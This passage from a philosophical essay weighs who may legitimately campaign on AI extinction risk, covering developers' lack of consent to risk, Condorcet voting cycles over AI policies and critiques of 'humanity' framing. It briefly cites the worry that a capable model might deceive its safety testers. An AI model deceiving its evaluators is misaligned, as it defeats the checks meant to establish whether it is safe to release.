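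Rubenstein's third misuse of power, the *capacity for arbitrary interference*, is harder to accept as a misuse. It is the power to affect others significantly without any pressure to consider their interests and preferences. Suppose congressional staff had asked ENOUGH to draft Section 1502 and it had been too busy. Rubenstein thinks it would still have misused its power, though more mildly, by never questioning whether the request was legitimate. She thinks campaigners should minimise this capacity because weaker groups have a reason to flatter anyone who holds it. She cites the Congolese civil society leader Eric Kajemba, who said his side was unhappy with the two groups but ready to work with them because they were "very influential". She reads this as fear, though it could also be ordinary coalition politics. In Ghana, by contrast, democracy constrained Oxfam even though nobody had elected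 it, as officials attacked its report and local organisations debated it openly.

Finally, Rubenstein warns against "low-balling", or offering a weaker partner a deal that it would refuse if the background conditions were fairer. She compares it to charging $100 for a $15 shovel after a snowstorm. The buyer is better off with the shovel, but the seller has still exploited the weather. Since such a deal can help the weaker side, she asks only that campaigners be wary of making one. Oxfam may have done this by helping to fund the Ghanaian report, but she doesn't claim that it did, and an Oxfam official told her the organisations had handled the work equally.

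### A group that drafts a compute-control law

An American campaign group might believe that AI could soon kill everyone, but never claim to represent anybody. It could still write a bill requiring a government licence for any training run above a certain amount of computation, give the text to a friendly senator, and pick five of the six witnesses for the hearing.

To apply the basic-interests test, we would look for poor people who could lose something essential, such as builders in a town that depends on a new data centre, or patients of a clinic abroad that relies on AI models the bill would hold back. The Congolese miners gained little from Section 1502 if its critics are right, but the bill might save the builders and patients, along with others, if the risk from AI is real. So the result depends on how large the risk is and how much the bill would reduce it. Rubenstein says her principles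 aren't hard-and-fast rules, and the first half of this one can't be right if read literally, because it would forbid a bill that prevented extinction if one poor family lost its livelihood.

The group does much worse on displacement. Its witnesses take seats that could have gone to an engineer who thinks the threshold is unworkable, a union official from the town or a doctor from the clinic. The clinic's patients can't vote in American elections, so the hearing may be their only chance to influence the law. Taking those seats is a misuse of power even if the bill is excellent. The group could fix this fairly easily by publishing its draft well before the hearing and letting the committee's staff choose the witnesses, or at least by suggesting some of its own critics.

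If the senator now calls the group whenever an AI bill comes up, the group has the capacity for arbitrary interference whether or not it takes the call. A small research organisation that hopes to testify next year has a reason not to criticise the group. The group could recommend other people, but the committee could do more, for instance by always hearing from opponents of a bill.

Now suppose the group decides which questions a report will cover, then offers a struggling association of foreign clinics money to co-sign it. The association accepts because it needs the money. This looks like low-balling if the association is poor partly because of injustice. Rubenstein's example of a fairer offer gives the weaker partner a say in proportion to its expertise or the number of people it represents, rather than to what it can pay.

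The group will probably reply that such faults are trivial next to extinction. Rubenstein accepts that campaigners may sometimes be justified in misusing their power to prevent much worse abuses by others. But she treats Section 1502 as a warning about that reasoning, because the people the campaigners helped silence were arguing that the remedy wouldn't work. High stakes make this mistake more harmful. If everyone's life depends on setting the threshold correctly, the group has more reason than most to hear from a hostile engineer.

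A group that only publishes warnings passes these tests much more easily. It may compete with others for attention, but it doesn't decide who else gets to speak.

### Montanaro's defence of self-appointed representatives

Laura Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017), takes *The Economist*'s question more seriously than Rubenstein does. She calls people who claim to represent others without an election or a public office "self-appointed representatives". Her examples include Martin Luther King Jr. and the musician Bono, who campaigns on poverty and disease in Africa. She argues that they become representatives when the relevant decision-makers accept their claim, as the leaders of the G8 countries did with Bono. This acceptance does not settle whether they are *democratic* representatives, but in her view they can be.

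The case for self-appointed advocates rests on the idea that people affected by a decision should have some say in it. Montanaro's *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* places this idea at the heart of most modern democratic theory. Elections often fail to give people that say. A voter has a single vote to cover dozens of issues, and people affected by another country's laws have no vote there. A self-appointed representative can reach people whom elections leave out. Such representatives lack the coercive powers of legislators and work mainly through publicity and persuasion, so Montanaro doesn't ask them to win elections. But she does look for another way for the people they speak for to authorise them and hold them to account.

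Montanaro's test compares the *claimed constituency*, the people someone says they represent, with the *authorising constituency*, the people who can approve or reject what they do. Bono claims to represent Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but he seeks authorisation from the more than seven million members of ONE, which he co-founded. If few of those members are poor Africans, the arrangement may be paternalistic, even if it brings a lot of aid. She also asks how the representation affects the claimed constituency and others. People who can't authorise anyone may still benefit from it, but not in a recognisably democratic way.

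Unlike Rubenstein, Montanaro thinks it important to keep the word "representative", because without it we would tend to see these organisations as answerable mainly to their own members and funders. This is a good reason to use the word for any AI campaign that claims to speak for humanity while a handful of donors fund it. Under Rubenstein's principles, the campaign should not harm or displace people. Montanaro would also want those people to be able to tell the campaign that it is wrong.

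Montanaro and Rubenstein would therefore disagree about the Future of Life Institute's campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence. Aguirre claimed to speak for humanity, but only about one person in 60,000 has signed the institute's statement, and everyone who signed already agreed with it. The institute's poll is somewhat better evidence because it included people who disagreed, but it covered only one country, and the people who answered it can't dismiss the institute's leaders. By Montanaro's test, the claim to speak for humanity is weak. Rubenstein would have less to object to, since a petition that anyone may sign or publicly oppose doesn't take anyone's place.

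Their verdicts would be reversed for a global organisation whose ten million members elect its board and vote on its policies. If it drafted the compute-control bill and picked the witnesses, Montanaro could give it real credit for its members' authorisation, though she would still ask how the bill affected everyone else. Rubenstein would object to the choice of witnesses as strongly as before. She seems right, because the members' approval doesn't make up for shutting out the engineer who thinks the bill won't work.

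Montanaro and Rubenstein would also disagree about a scientist who testifies at the hearing only in her own name. Montanaro's test wouldn't apply, because the scientist doesn't claim to represent anyone. Rubenstein would still want to know who invited her and who was left out.

Rubenstein's advice to step back is harder to follow when the group is all of humanity. Campaigners on Congo could have made way for Congolese organisations, but no organisation has an obviously better claim to speak for eight billion people. On AI, her advice is most useful when advocates speak for narrower groups, such as the builders and the patients. The lawyers in Bliss's study work for future generations, who can't give them the authorisation Montanaro's standard requires and have no organisation of their own to displace. The lawyers are therefore most likely to displace living people who have different ideas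 about what future generations need.

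## The case that consent is owed by those who create the risk

Campaigners can also ask who gave AI developers permission to endanger everyone. On this view, people should demand a mandate from developers rather than from campaigners. A campaigner is only objecting to a risk, whereas a developer who thinks AI might kill everyone and builds it anyway exposes eight billion people to that risk without asking them.

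Amodei has more or less conceded that he has no such permission. Fortune (2025) reports that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for wanting regulation. In the same interview, according to CBS News, he called the work "an experiment" and described Anthropic as trying to put guardrails on it. If it is an experiment, the people running it should need consent from those it puts at risk, as doctors do when they experiment on people.

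### The taxi and the revolver

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge starts to lift. Any sane passenger would say no if the driver offered to jump the gap, saving five minutes but with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström compares this driver to Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe, far more was at stake than in the taxi, and Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. It is doubtful that the higher stakes do, because the possible benefits are larger too. A passenger who wouldn't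 agree to jump a bridge to save five minutes might agree to it on the way to a hospital.

OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show the decision was right. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the example of an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, she was wrong to allow the crossing. Häggström gives a real example from 1945, when Manhattan Project physicists were not certain that the first nuclear test wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway, although the physicists didn't yet know that the atmosphere couldn't ignite.

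Stuart Russell makes a harsher comparison. He says governments commit "a total dereliction of duty" when they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). In another version, quoted in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he adds "without our permission". One bullet in six chambers gives about a 17% chance of death, and Häggström notes that Amodei put the risk from AI at 10 to 25% in 2023. The comparison is less fair about benefits, since a victim of Russian roulette gets nothing in return for the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has instead compared building superintelligence to risky surgery.

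Altman seems to accept the principle behind these comparisons. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Chris Anderson of TED asked whether he would press a button that would probably give his son an unbelievable life but had a 10% chance of destroying him. "In the literal case, no," Altman said, adding that he didn't feel he was doing that with his work. He disputes that the button describes his work, but he doesn't claim that he may gamble with other people's lives at those odds.

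### Why strangers may drive past your house

Driving through a town slightly raises each resident's risk of being killed. A right not to be exposed to any risk of death, which might seem to follow from a right not to be killed, would therefore forbid it. Hansson points out that a right against every such risk would make human society impossible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls this the "Paralysis Problem" and concludes that it seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can explain how much risk is too much.

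The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that believers in natural rights could say how much risk violates someone's rights. They might say that an action does so if its expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds a fixed limit. But in their tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit would have to be extremely low. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley took from US transport policy, a penny's worth of risk is a 1 in 700 million chance of death, which a year of driving around someone's neighbourhood could exceed.

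Nozick considered three ways society could treat a risky action: forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not the harm happens. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers what people owe to those who suffer severe harm from activities that benefit society. But after human extinction, nobody would be alive to pay or receive compensation.

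Developers would therefore have to pay everyone in advance. At $7 million per life, a one in a million chance of extinction would cost $7 per person, or $56 billion in total, which the largest technology companies could perhaps afford. A 1% chance would cost $70,000 per person, or $560 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. These figures are very rough, because people in poorer countries might accept less, and the $7 million figure is based on much smaller risks. But they suggest that a developer could meet the objection by paying people only if the risk were tiny.

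Nozick also noticed that mines and trains can put passers-by at as much risk as compulsory Russian roulette, if the revolver has enough empty chambers. A society might still allow the trains and ban the game, because trains are useful. So probability alone can't justify Russell's comparison, and his opponents can fairly ask what society would gain from AI. But Nozick added that in a state of nature, where people live without a government, no central body would be entitled to decide which risks are worth taking. The world is still more or less in that position when a risk crosses every border.

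### A system that the exposed person could accept

Hansson begins with the assumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that something can override it. He then tries out five conditions for overriding it, each meant to repair a fault in the one before:

- **The total benefits outweigh the risk.** This would let a factory make its neighbours ill if the rest of the country profited enough.
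- **The exposed person gains more than she risks.** This protects the neighbours, but it would stop all traffic, since she gains nothing from most strangers' driving.
- **People expose one another to the same risk, and each gains from the exchange.** Drivers can now drive. But she can't accept fumes from a factory whose products she never uses in return for goods from a factory near somebody else's home.
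- **The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.** This allows the exchange between factories. It also allows a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
- **The system is also equitable.** She must get a fair share of its advantages. Hansson settles on this condition as a preliminary proposal.

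People often defend weighing total benefits against total risks by arguing that it saves the most lives over many decisions, as with rules on seat belts. Hansson replies that this argument can't cover an event such as nuclear war, because no number of later decisions could even it out. The same is true of extinction.

Under his final condition, a developer has to justify the risk to each person exposed. For a farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot, AI might mean better medicine and cheaper goods. If her added chance of death were one in a billion, she would probably benefit overall. If it were 10%, the benefits to her would have to be enormous, and she could still reject the arrangement as unfair if most of the wealth stayed in California. The developers also can't defend the risk as drivers can, because she imposes no comparable risk on them.

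"Equitable" is vague, and Hansson doesn't say who decides what counts as equitable. But his condition explains how ordinary technologies can be permissible without everyone's individual agreement, and why a technology that might kill everyone needs a much better justification.

### Faust's bargain with other people's lives

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He suspects that each time he crosses a street, he has a greater than 1 in 10³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he crosses anyway. A one-in-a-million risk is harder to accept, because with eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths for a single product. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

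The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He argues that humanity faces other dangers and that AI might save us from them. This may be a reasonable personal choice, but Faust staked only his own soul. Hansson notes that it matters morally whether someone seeking a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's.

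Häggström also warns against applying such a number to one product at a time. If OpenAI could accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, it could accept the same for its successor, and its rivals could do the same for theirs. If the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 such releases. Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but he puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. He also thinks their safety tests can't show this, partly because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a sufficiently capable model might deceive the testers.

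Häggström asks for collective, democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He rejects the simpler demand for individual consent, as in medicine, where each patient can refuse. If everyone on earth could veto a large project, technological progress would stop, and Hansson warns that universal vetoes would produce a "society of stalemates".

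Häggström's standard can conflict with Hansson's. If 60% of humanity voted to let the companies continue, that would seem to give Häggström the collective consent he asks for, but Hansson would still want to know whether the other 40% were getting a fair deal. An American election would satisfy neither of them, because most of the people at risk couldn't vote in it.

### What developers can say in reply

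In The Oprah Podcast's *The Co-Founders of Claude AI Tell Oprah About the Impact Artificial Intelligence*, Oprah Winfrey asked Amodei a question suggested by Anthropic's own model, Claude: how did he justify the risk of extinction to people who "didn't get a vote"? He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which led to powerful weapons but was still worth having. Like every other technology, the steam engine was developed without everyone's consent, but its inventors didn't generally expect that it might kill everyone, and the Industrial Revolution left survivors who could pass factory laws.

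Many AI developers think their products might wipe out humanity. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a departing Anthropic safety researcher accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the popular version of the argument in its title. One weakness of this version is that it condemns only developers who admit the risk. A driver who never thinks about his brakes is still negligent if they are obviously failing, so a developer's duty should likewise depend on the evidence rather than on the developer's beliefs. Campaigners then have to supply that evidence and can't just quote the developers.

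Amodei also told Winfrey that many companies were building AI and that, while he could steer the train, "You can't stop the train." Russell is sympathetic. According to Bove, he believes that each of the main chief executives wants to disarm, but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone. Häggström replies that explaining a behaviour doesn't excuse it. His reply needs a small qualification, because if a careful company really lowers the total risk by joining the race, the people exposed to that risk are better off. But the company is judging its own conduct, and this defence gives it no reason to oppose an agreement that would stop everyone. Within months, Amodei himself wrote that the industry must slow down.

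A more serious objection is that stopping AI development also harms people who never agreed to it. Amodei hopes that AI will help produce new drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's within a few years, and some patients will die if those drugs come later. Nozick thought that people who forbid someone an ordinary activity for their own safety should compensate that person, as when they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive. He thought they owed no compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who loses money because they forbid an unusually dangerous process.

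By that reasoning, if the danger is real, nobody owes AI companies compensation for lost profits. The patients' case is different because they aren't holding the revolver. It seems right that they can't demand a cure developed by gambling with everyone else's lives, but this reply gets weaker as the risk gets smaller. Whoever imposes a pause should therefore have to justify it to the patients, just as a developer has to justify the risk to the farmer.

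Finally, developers can say they do have authorisation from their customers, their investors and the law. When Anderson proposed a small summit to agree on safety limits, Altman said he was "much more interested" in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted. His example was an image generator whose restrictions OpenAI had relaxed because users disliked them. Users are a good authority on what pictures they want to make, but they can't accept a risk of death on behalf of people who don't use the product, any more than taxi passengers can consent for pedestrians. Investors, likewise, have agreed only to risk their own money.

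The law is a better answer, because legislators have a mandate and could have banned this work. But a legislature may fail to act because it is undecided, badly informed or deadlocked, so its inaction doesn't amount to approval. American legislators also can't consent on behalf of the farmer in Kenya.

### Who may take the wheel

In Häggström's example, the passengers can refuse to let the driver jump the bridge. Their refusal doesn't determine whether he should wait or find another route. If he accelerates anyway, their refusal also doesn't determine which of them may grab the wheel, or whether grabbing it would be any safer.

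If the argument succeeds, developers may not build something merely because nobody has forbidden it. They would have to show that the risk is very small or get proper consent to it. Several policies could meet this demand, including a pause, licences with a strict limit on risk, and a public project that voters had approved, though a public project might be as dangerous as the private ones. Häggström says that the companies should stop and that "fierce regulation" will probably be needed, first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. He does not address how to achieve this in his essay.

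The developers' lack of a mandate doesn't give their critics one, and a ban would also bind people who would happily take the risk. Russell avoids this difficulty by addressing his complaint to governments, which already have the authority to stop the developers, at least companies on their own territory.

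## The case that agreeing on survival does not settle what to do

A government that accepted Russell's complaint would still have to choose a policy, and it couldn't determine which one just from its citizens' wish to stay alive. Critics of the argument from survival think this defeats it. They can grant that everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction, and even that the danger is real, but deny that having this interest means agreeing to a remedy.

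### Better than what?

The political philosopher Brian Barry made points that support this objection in *The Public Interest* (1964), although he was defending the idea that a public interest exists. He proposed that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want, whatever that may be. People can therefore be wrong about their interests because they can be wrong about what a policy will do. Anyone who calls a policy good for somebody is also comparing it with another policy, often without saying which.

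Whether a policy is in people's interest depends on what it is compared with, so a campaigner can mislead people by choosing a bad enough alternative. Barry noted that unemployment and stagnation look good compared with nuclear war. A global cap on computing power is in everyone's interest if the alternative is certain extinction, but so is almost anything else, including a worldwide dictatorship. If the alternative is a testing regime that reduces the risk just as much at a tenth of the cost, the cap is in hardly anyone's interest. A campaigner who offers the public a choice between a cap and extinction may be right that nothing else would work, but that is what people disagree about, and their shared wish to survive can't settle it.

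A critic could also use this kind of comparison in reverse, to deny that people have any common interests. Barry observed that any ordinary proposal serves him less well than a tax of one pound on everybody, payable to him. He thought both comparisons irrelevant, and suggested considering only proposals that treat everyone affected in the same way. A slave owner, for example, does best under a law that lets owners assault slaves and not the reverse. But if the only options are that nobody may assault anyone or that everybody may, everyone is better off with the first.

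The main remedies for AI risk don't affect everyone equally. Barry gives the example of a journalist whom the law forces to reveal her sources. She gains a little security as a member of the public, but she may lose more than that as a journalist, in which case the law is against her net interest. An employee of a chip maker could be in the same position if a compute cap led to her losing her job. The gain would far outweigh that loss if the cap saved her from a likely death, but it might not if the cap only slightly reduced a small risk.

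*The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973), which builds on Barry's analysis, describes three large programmes competing for limited funds: one for jobs, one for health and education, and one for defence. Each may be in the public interest compared with doing less about its own problem. But unless there is a tie, only one can be in the public interest compared with the other two. Campaigners for a pause, for safety research and for pandemic prevention could likewise all truthfully claim to serve the public, and someone would still have to choose between them.

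### Three voters who all want to live

Suppose an engineer, a nurse and a diplomat must choose among three policies. Testing rules would require companies to pass government safety tests before releasing a model. A conditional pause would stop development if an agreed warning sign appeared. A global compute cap would limit the size of training runs everywhere.

The engineer wants the lightest rule that might work. The nurse fears that a capable model could deceive its testers, so he would rather stop the work or, failing that, limit the chips. The diplomat prefers the cap on chips because they are the easiest thing for governments to count. She likes the pause least because she expects countries to argue for years about whether the warning sign has appeared, while testing would do some good in the meantime.

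| Rank | Engineer | Nurse | Diplomat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Testing rules | Conditional pause | Compute cap |
| Second | Conditional pause | Compute cap | Testing rules |
| Third | Compute cap | Testing rules | Conditional pause |
| Last | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

If they vote on two policies at a time, the results are:

- Testing rules beat the pause by two votes to one, with the engineer and the diplomat in favour.
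- The pause beats the cap by two to one, with the engineer and the nurse in favour.
- The cap beats testing rules by two to one, with the nurse and the diplomat in favour.

The majority preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. All three voters prefer any of the three policies to extinction, but whichever policy they adopt, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

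The person who sets the order of voting can therefore pick the winner, because the policy that enters last always wins. If the voters first choose between testing rules and the pause, testing rules win and then lose to the cap. If they start with the pause and the cap, the pause wins and then loses to testing rules. A campaign group that helps a committee plan its votes could exploit this without misleading anyone about the danger.

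This circle depends on the diplomat preferring both the strictest policy and the lightest to the one in between. If everyone had a favourite level of strictness and liked policies less the further they were from it, one policy would beat both of the others. But it would win because of how people ranked the remedies, and nobody could have deduced those rankings from their shared ranking of extinction.

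The example also oversimplifies the choice by assuming that a policy either prevents extinction or doesn't, whereas real policies change its probability. Two people who both think extinction is the worst possible outcome can disagree about how much to give up to make it one percentage point less likely. Aaronson and Häggström, for instance, disagree about what chance of extinction is acceptable, though neither wants humanity to die out.

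### What a reasonable person could refuse

A majority vote would settle the matter in practice if it produced a winner, but many political philosophers ask for more than a majority when a law forces people to do something. They apply the *test of reasonable rejection*, which requires coercive rules to rest on grounds that no reasonable person could reject. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* gives a strict version, in which a coercive law passes only if every reasonable citizen has reason to endorse it. Supporters of this version think that respect for people as free and equal requires it, and that it separates legitimate authority from brute force.

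According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, philosophers had given up on actual consent by Kant's time and turned to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would have reason to accept. They wanted to be able to justify some uses of power that people in fact oppose. The test therefore depends on people's grounds for refusing a law, not on how many people refuse or support it.

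People can ignore a warning, so it doesn't need a justification that no one could reasonably reject. But under a compute cap, a data centre owner who has read the same evidence and thinks the risk is tiny must still switch off machines or face a penalty. The case for the cap relies on an estimate of the danger, a view about how much safety is worth and a prediction that the cap would work. The owner could reasonably reject any of these while wanting to live as much as anyone else. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the same standard to estimates of the danger.

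The size of the burden matters too. A law that made the owner report large training runs once a year would also be coercive, but he would struggle to find reasonable grounds for refusing an afternoon's paperwork, even if he thought the risk was small. A cap that closed his business would need a much stronger case. Campaigners can therefore pass the test more easily if they start with less burdensome measures, although these may not be enough if the danger is as close as Christiano thinks.

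Some philosophers apply the test to citizens as well as to laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes their view that people should not even advocate rules that they can't justify to those who would have to obey them. Anyone who signed a call for a prohibition would then need grounds that the data-centre owner couldn't reasonably reject. This seems too strict a limit on campaigning, because people often find out whether they can justify a rule by proposing it and hearing the objections. A campaigner who had to be sure beforehand might never learn that the engineer or the diplomat had a better idea.

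Philosophers also disagree about whether the test covers coercion alone. *Public Reason, Coercion, and Overlapping Consensus* (2024) reports that some want to extend it to things states do without coercing anyone. If they are right, a health ministry might need widely acceptable grounds before telling the public that AI could kill them, though a private lecturer still would not.

The test faces Hansson's problem with universal vetoes. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* acknowledges that letting each citizen veto any law they consider unjustified could lead to anarchism. The paper argues instead that the correct view of what is justified should prevail, even if some citizens deny that a law is justified. Campaigners can then say that the evidence of danger gives the owner a reason to accept the cap, whether or not he admits it. But they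 have to show that he does have that reason, and his wish to survive isn't enough to show it.

Campaigners can also apply the test to the absence of a law. Without one, developers may expose the farmer in Kenya to a risk that she could reasonably refuse, and police will remove anyone who tries to stop them by occupying a data centre. If the test covers that arrangement, both the cap and the lack of a cap might fail it. A philosopher who gives freedom the benefit of the doubt would then choose no cap. That choice is defensible when the freedom endangers only the person using it, but much less so when it endangers everyone.

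### Who belongs to "humanity"

Some critics object to the premise that a single humanity faces the danger. Erik Swyngedouw, a geographer at the University of Manchester, has argued this about climate politics for years. In a July 2025 lecture reported by ECPS (2025), a research centre on populism, he called the idea that "humanity" is at risk a fantasy that hides conflicts between classes and countries. He cited the wars in Gaza and Ukraine as evidence that no such united group exists. He noted that the top 10% of emitters produce nearly half of the carbon dioxide from energy use, while the poorest 10% produce only 0.2%.

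Swyngedouw argues that climate campaigners treat carbon dioxide as an outside enemy, much as right-wing populists treat migrants. Politicians can then promise to manage the gas with markets and technology without changing the economic system that produces it. He also rejects the idea of a catastrophe that is always about to happen, because many poor communities are already living through one. Critics could similarly object that talk of AI as a threat to humanity makes the software look like the enemy and draws attention away from the companies that build it and the investors who profit.

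The comparison with climate change is only partly fair. Climate change harms some people much more than others, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Swyngedouw's evidence shows that people have conflicting interests, but they can still have one in common, just as two countries at war can both want to avoid an asteroid. Many AI campaigners also do blame the companies by name. His argument is more convincing about what to do after the warning, because people who share a danger may have contributed to it very unequally and may have very different amounts to lose from each remedy.

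Swyngedouw's own solution is at least as open to dispute. He wants people to build a "real humanity" through political struggle. He calls this task "Communism", a name he borrows from the French writer Maurice Blanchot, and many of the people he wants to take it on would refuse.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They accuse people who concentrate on long-term AI risk of creating an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a campaign against it seems to take no political side. In their view, this lets campaigners avoid both "legitimate democratic questions", such as who should develop AI and under what constraints, and harms to people's rights that are harder to quantify.

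If you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any harm that affects only people alive today. Part of Loi and colleagues' argument is that this calculation makes one moral theory look like common ground, because it can't account for violations of rights and dignity. They are right about the calculation, but the argument from survival doesn't depend on it. Shulman and Thornley reached their conclusion by counting benefits to living Americans, and Christiano was talking about the next three years.

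Loi and colleagues also suspect that AI companies like to discuss extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits in the near term. That suspicion is more plausible when the proposal is grants for safety research than when it is a pause, which would threaten profits at once. They also object that people treat superintelligence as inevitable rather than as one possible outcome that policy may promote or avoid. Campaigners for a prohibition would agree. They disagree with AlgorithmWatch mainly about how likely and how near the danger is, and so about which problem deserves attention first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan raised the same question about the 2023 statement.

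### When the response does the harm

Cremer and Kemp (2024), critics within the field of existential risk, make a related case in *Democratising Risk*. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, but argue that people agree much less beyond that, and that researchers hide this by using "existential risk" to cover the loss of humanity's potential. People have to decide what that potential is before they can say what threatens it.

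Their most striking example is an early and influential definition by Bostrom, which counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would qualify, and so would human extinction in a nuclear war next year. Many people would happily choose the first. A campaigner who gains support by talking about survival and then relies on this definition is using that support for something people did not agree to.

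Cremer and Kemp also warn of *response risk*, the chance that measures against a danger cause harm themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already includes this risk in its assessments. Governments often react to a threat by taking emergency powers, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the law later supported mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments that grab power may also be bad at organising relief.

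Fear of extinction could justify stronger measures than fear of terrorism does. Bostrom has described a system to protect against devastating new technologies in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers could send drones or police to intervene. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could exploit such ideas. They add that the states and large technology firms that would run the surveillance often create the danger themselves. A compute cap raises similar questions about who would inspect the data centres, what else the inspectors could look at and who could dismiss them.

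Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field should ask who gets to recommend policies and who gets to choose between them. They want it to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values, and to submit its recommendations to deliberative assemblies and ordinary citizens for approval. They expect this to improve decisions as well as make them fairer, because a varied group can catch mistakes that similar experts share.

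They criticise Ord for recommending research into safe advanced AI when he could have recommended delaying or stopping its development, and they think the field dismisses bans far too quickly, so they are not allies of the AI companies. As evidence that countries can hold a technology back, they cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curbed research in that area. They also note that citizens are often more cautious about risk than their governments. If so, a public vote could produce stricter rules than many experts would propose. Response risk also counts against inaction, because doing nothing about a real danger is also a response.

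### What people can do with a shared end

Campaigners can reply that a shared wish to survive rules out some policies. Nobody who wants to live could support a law that forbade companies to check whether their models were dangerous, unless they thought the checks themselves would increase the danger. If the engineer, the nurse and the diplomat also thought that having no rules was the worst outcome short of extinction, they would all prefer any of the three policies to a deadlock, and choosing one at random would be better than arguing for ever. But wanting to survive doesn't commit them to that ranking. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny may prefer no rules to a global cap, so campaigners have to argue for the ranking.

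Barry offers them a more ambitious reply. He thought that disputes about defence and disarmament were largely about how to achieve obvious common goals, such as national survival. Such disputes have a right answer, and if everyone stands to gain equally from finding it, a majority may be a good guide. He illustrated this with a theorem, also by Condorcet. Suppose a thousand people vote between two answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and each person is right 51% of the time, independently of the others. If the vote is 510 to 490, the majority has about a 69% chance of being right. If it is 600 to 400, the chance is 99.97%.

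Much of the voters' disagreement in the example is of this kind. The nurse believes that models can fool tests, and the diplomat believes that countries would argue about the warning sign, and either could be wrong. But by the same theorem, if each voter is right only 49% of the time, a large majority is almost certainly wrong. Barry thought that most people's opinions on the best economic policies were likely to be "worthless", and their opinions on compute caps may be no better. People who have all read the same alarming headline also aren't judging independently, and a chip maker stands to gain more from some answers than from others.

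A simpler reply is that people disagree about every policy. Everyone wants to avoid dying in a fire, but they still disagree about sprinklers, building materials and who should pay for them. Nobody thinks this bars a fire-safety campaigner from proposing a sprinkler law. If disagreement about the means disqualified people who want a pause, it would also disqualify people who want no rules, since they don't have everyone's agreement either. The objection is therefore a poor reason to stop campaigning, though it does give campaigners a good reason not to tell people that by wanting to live they have already agreed to a remedy.

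Advocacy can also help people get past such disagreements. Suppose a campaigner persuades the diplomat that independent inspectors could quickly determine whether the warning sign had appeared, and the diplomat moves the pause above testing rules. The pause now beats each of the other policies two votes to one, which breaks the circle. The campaigner needed no mandate to talk to her, and the three voters still made the decision. An opponent could also have broken the circle by persuading the nurse that the tests were harder to fool than he thought. If the nurse then moved testing rules above the cap, testing rules would win.

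## Whether everyone has the same interest in survival

The engineer, the nurse and the diplomat disagreed about policy, but they all wanted to survive. That could mean their own survival, that of everyone now alive, or that of the human species. An event that killed everybody would end all three, so they are easy to treat as a single interest.

In other cases, the survival of people now alive conflicts with the survival of the species. If everyone took a drug that stopped ageing but caused infertility, the people now alive would do very well, but the species would die out with them. A two-hundred-year halt to AI research could make humanity's future much safer, but everyone who voted for it would probably die before it ended, some from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Campaigners who appeal to the wish to survive therefore have to specify whose survival they mean, because the two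 goals can require opposite policies.

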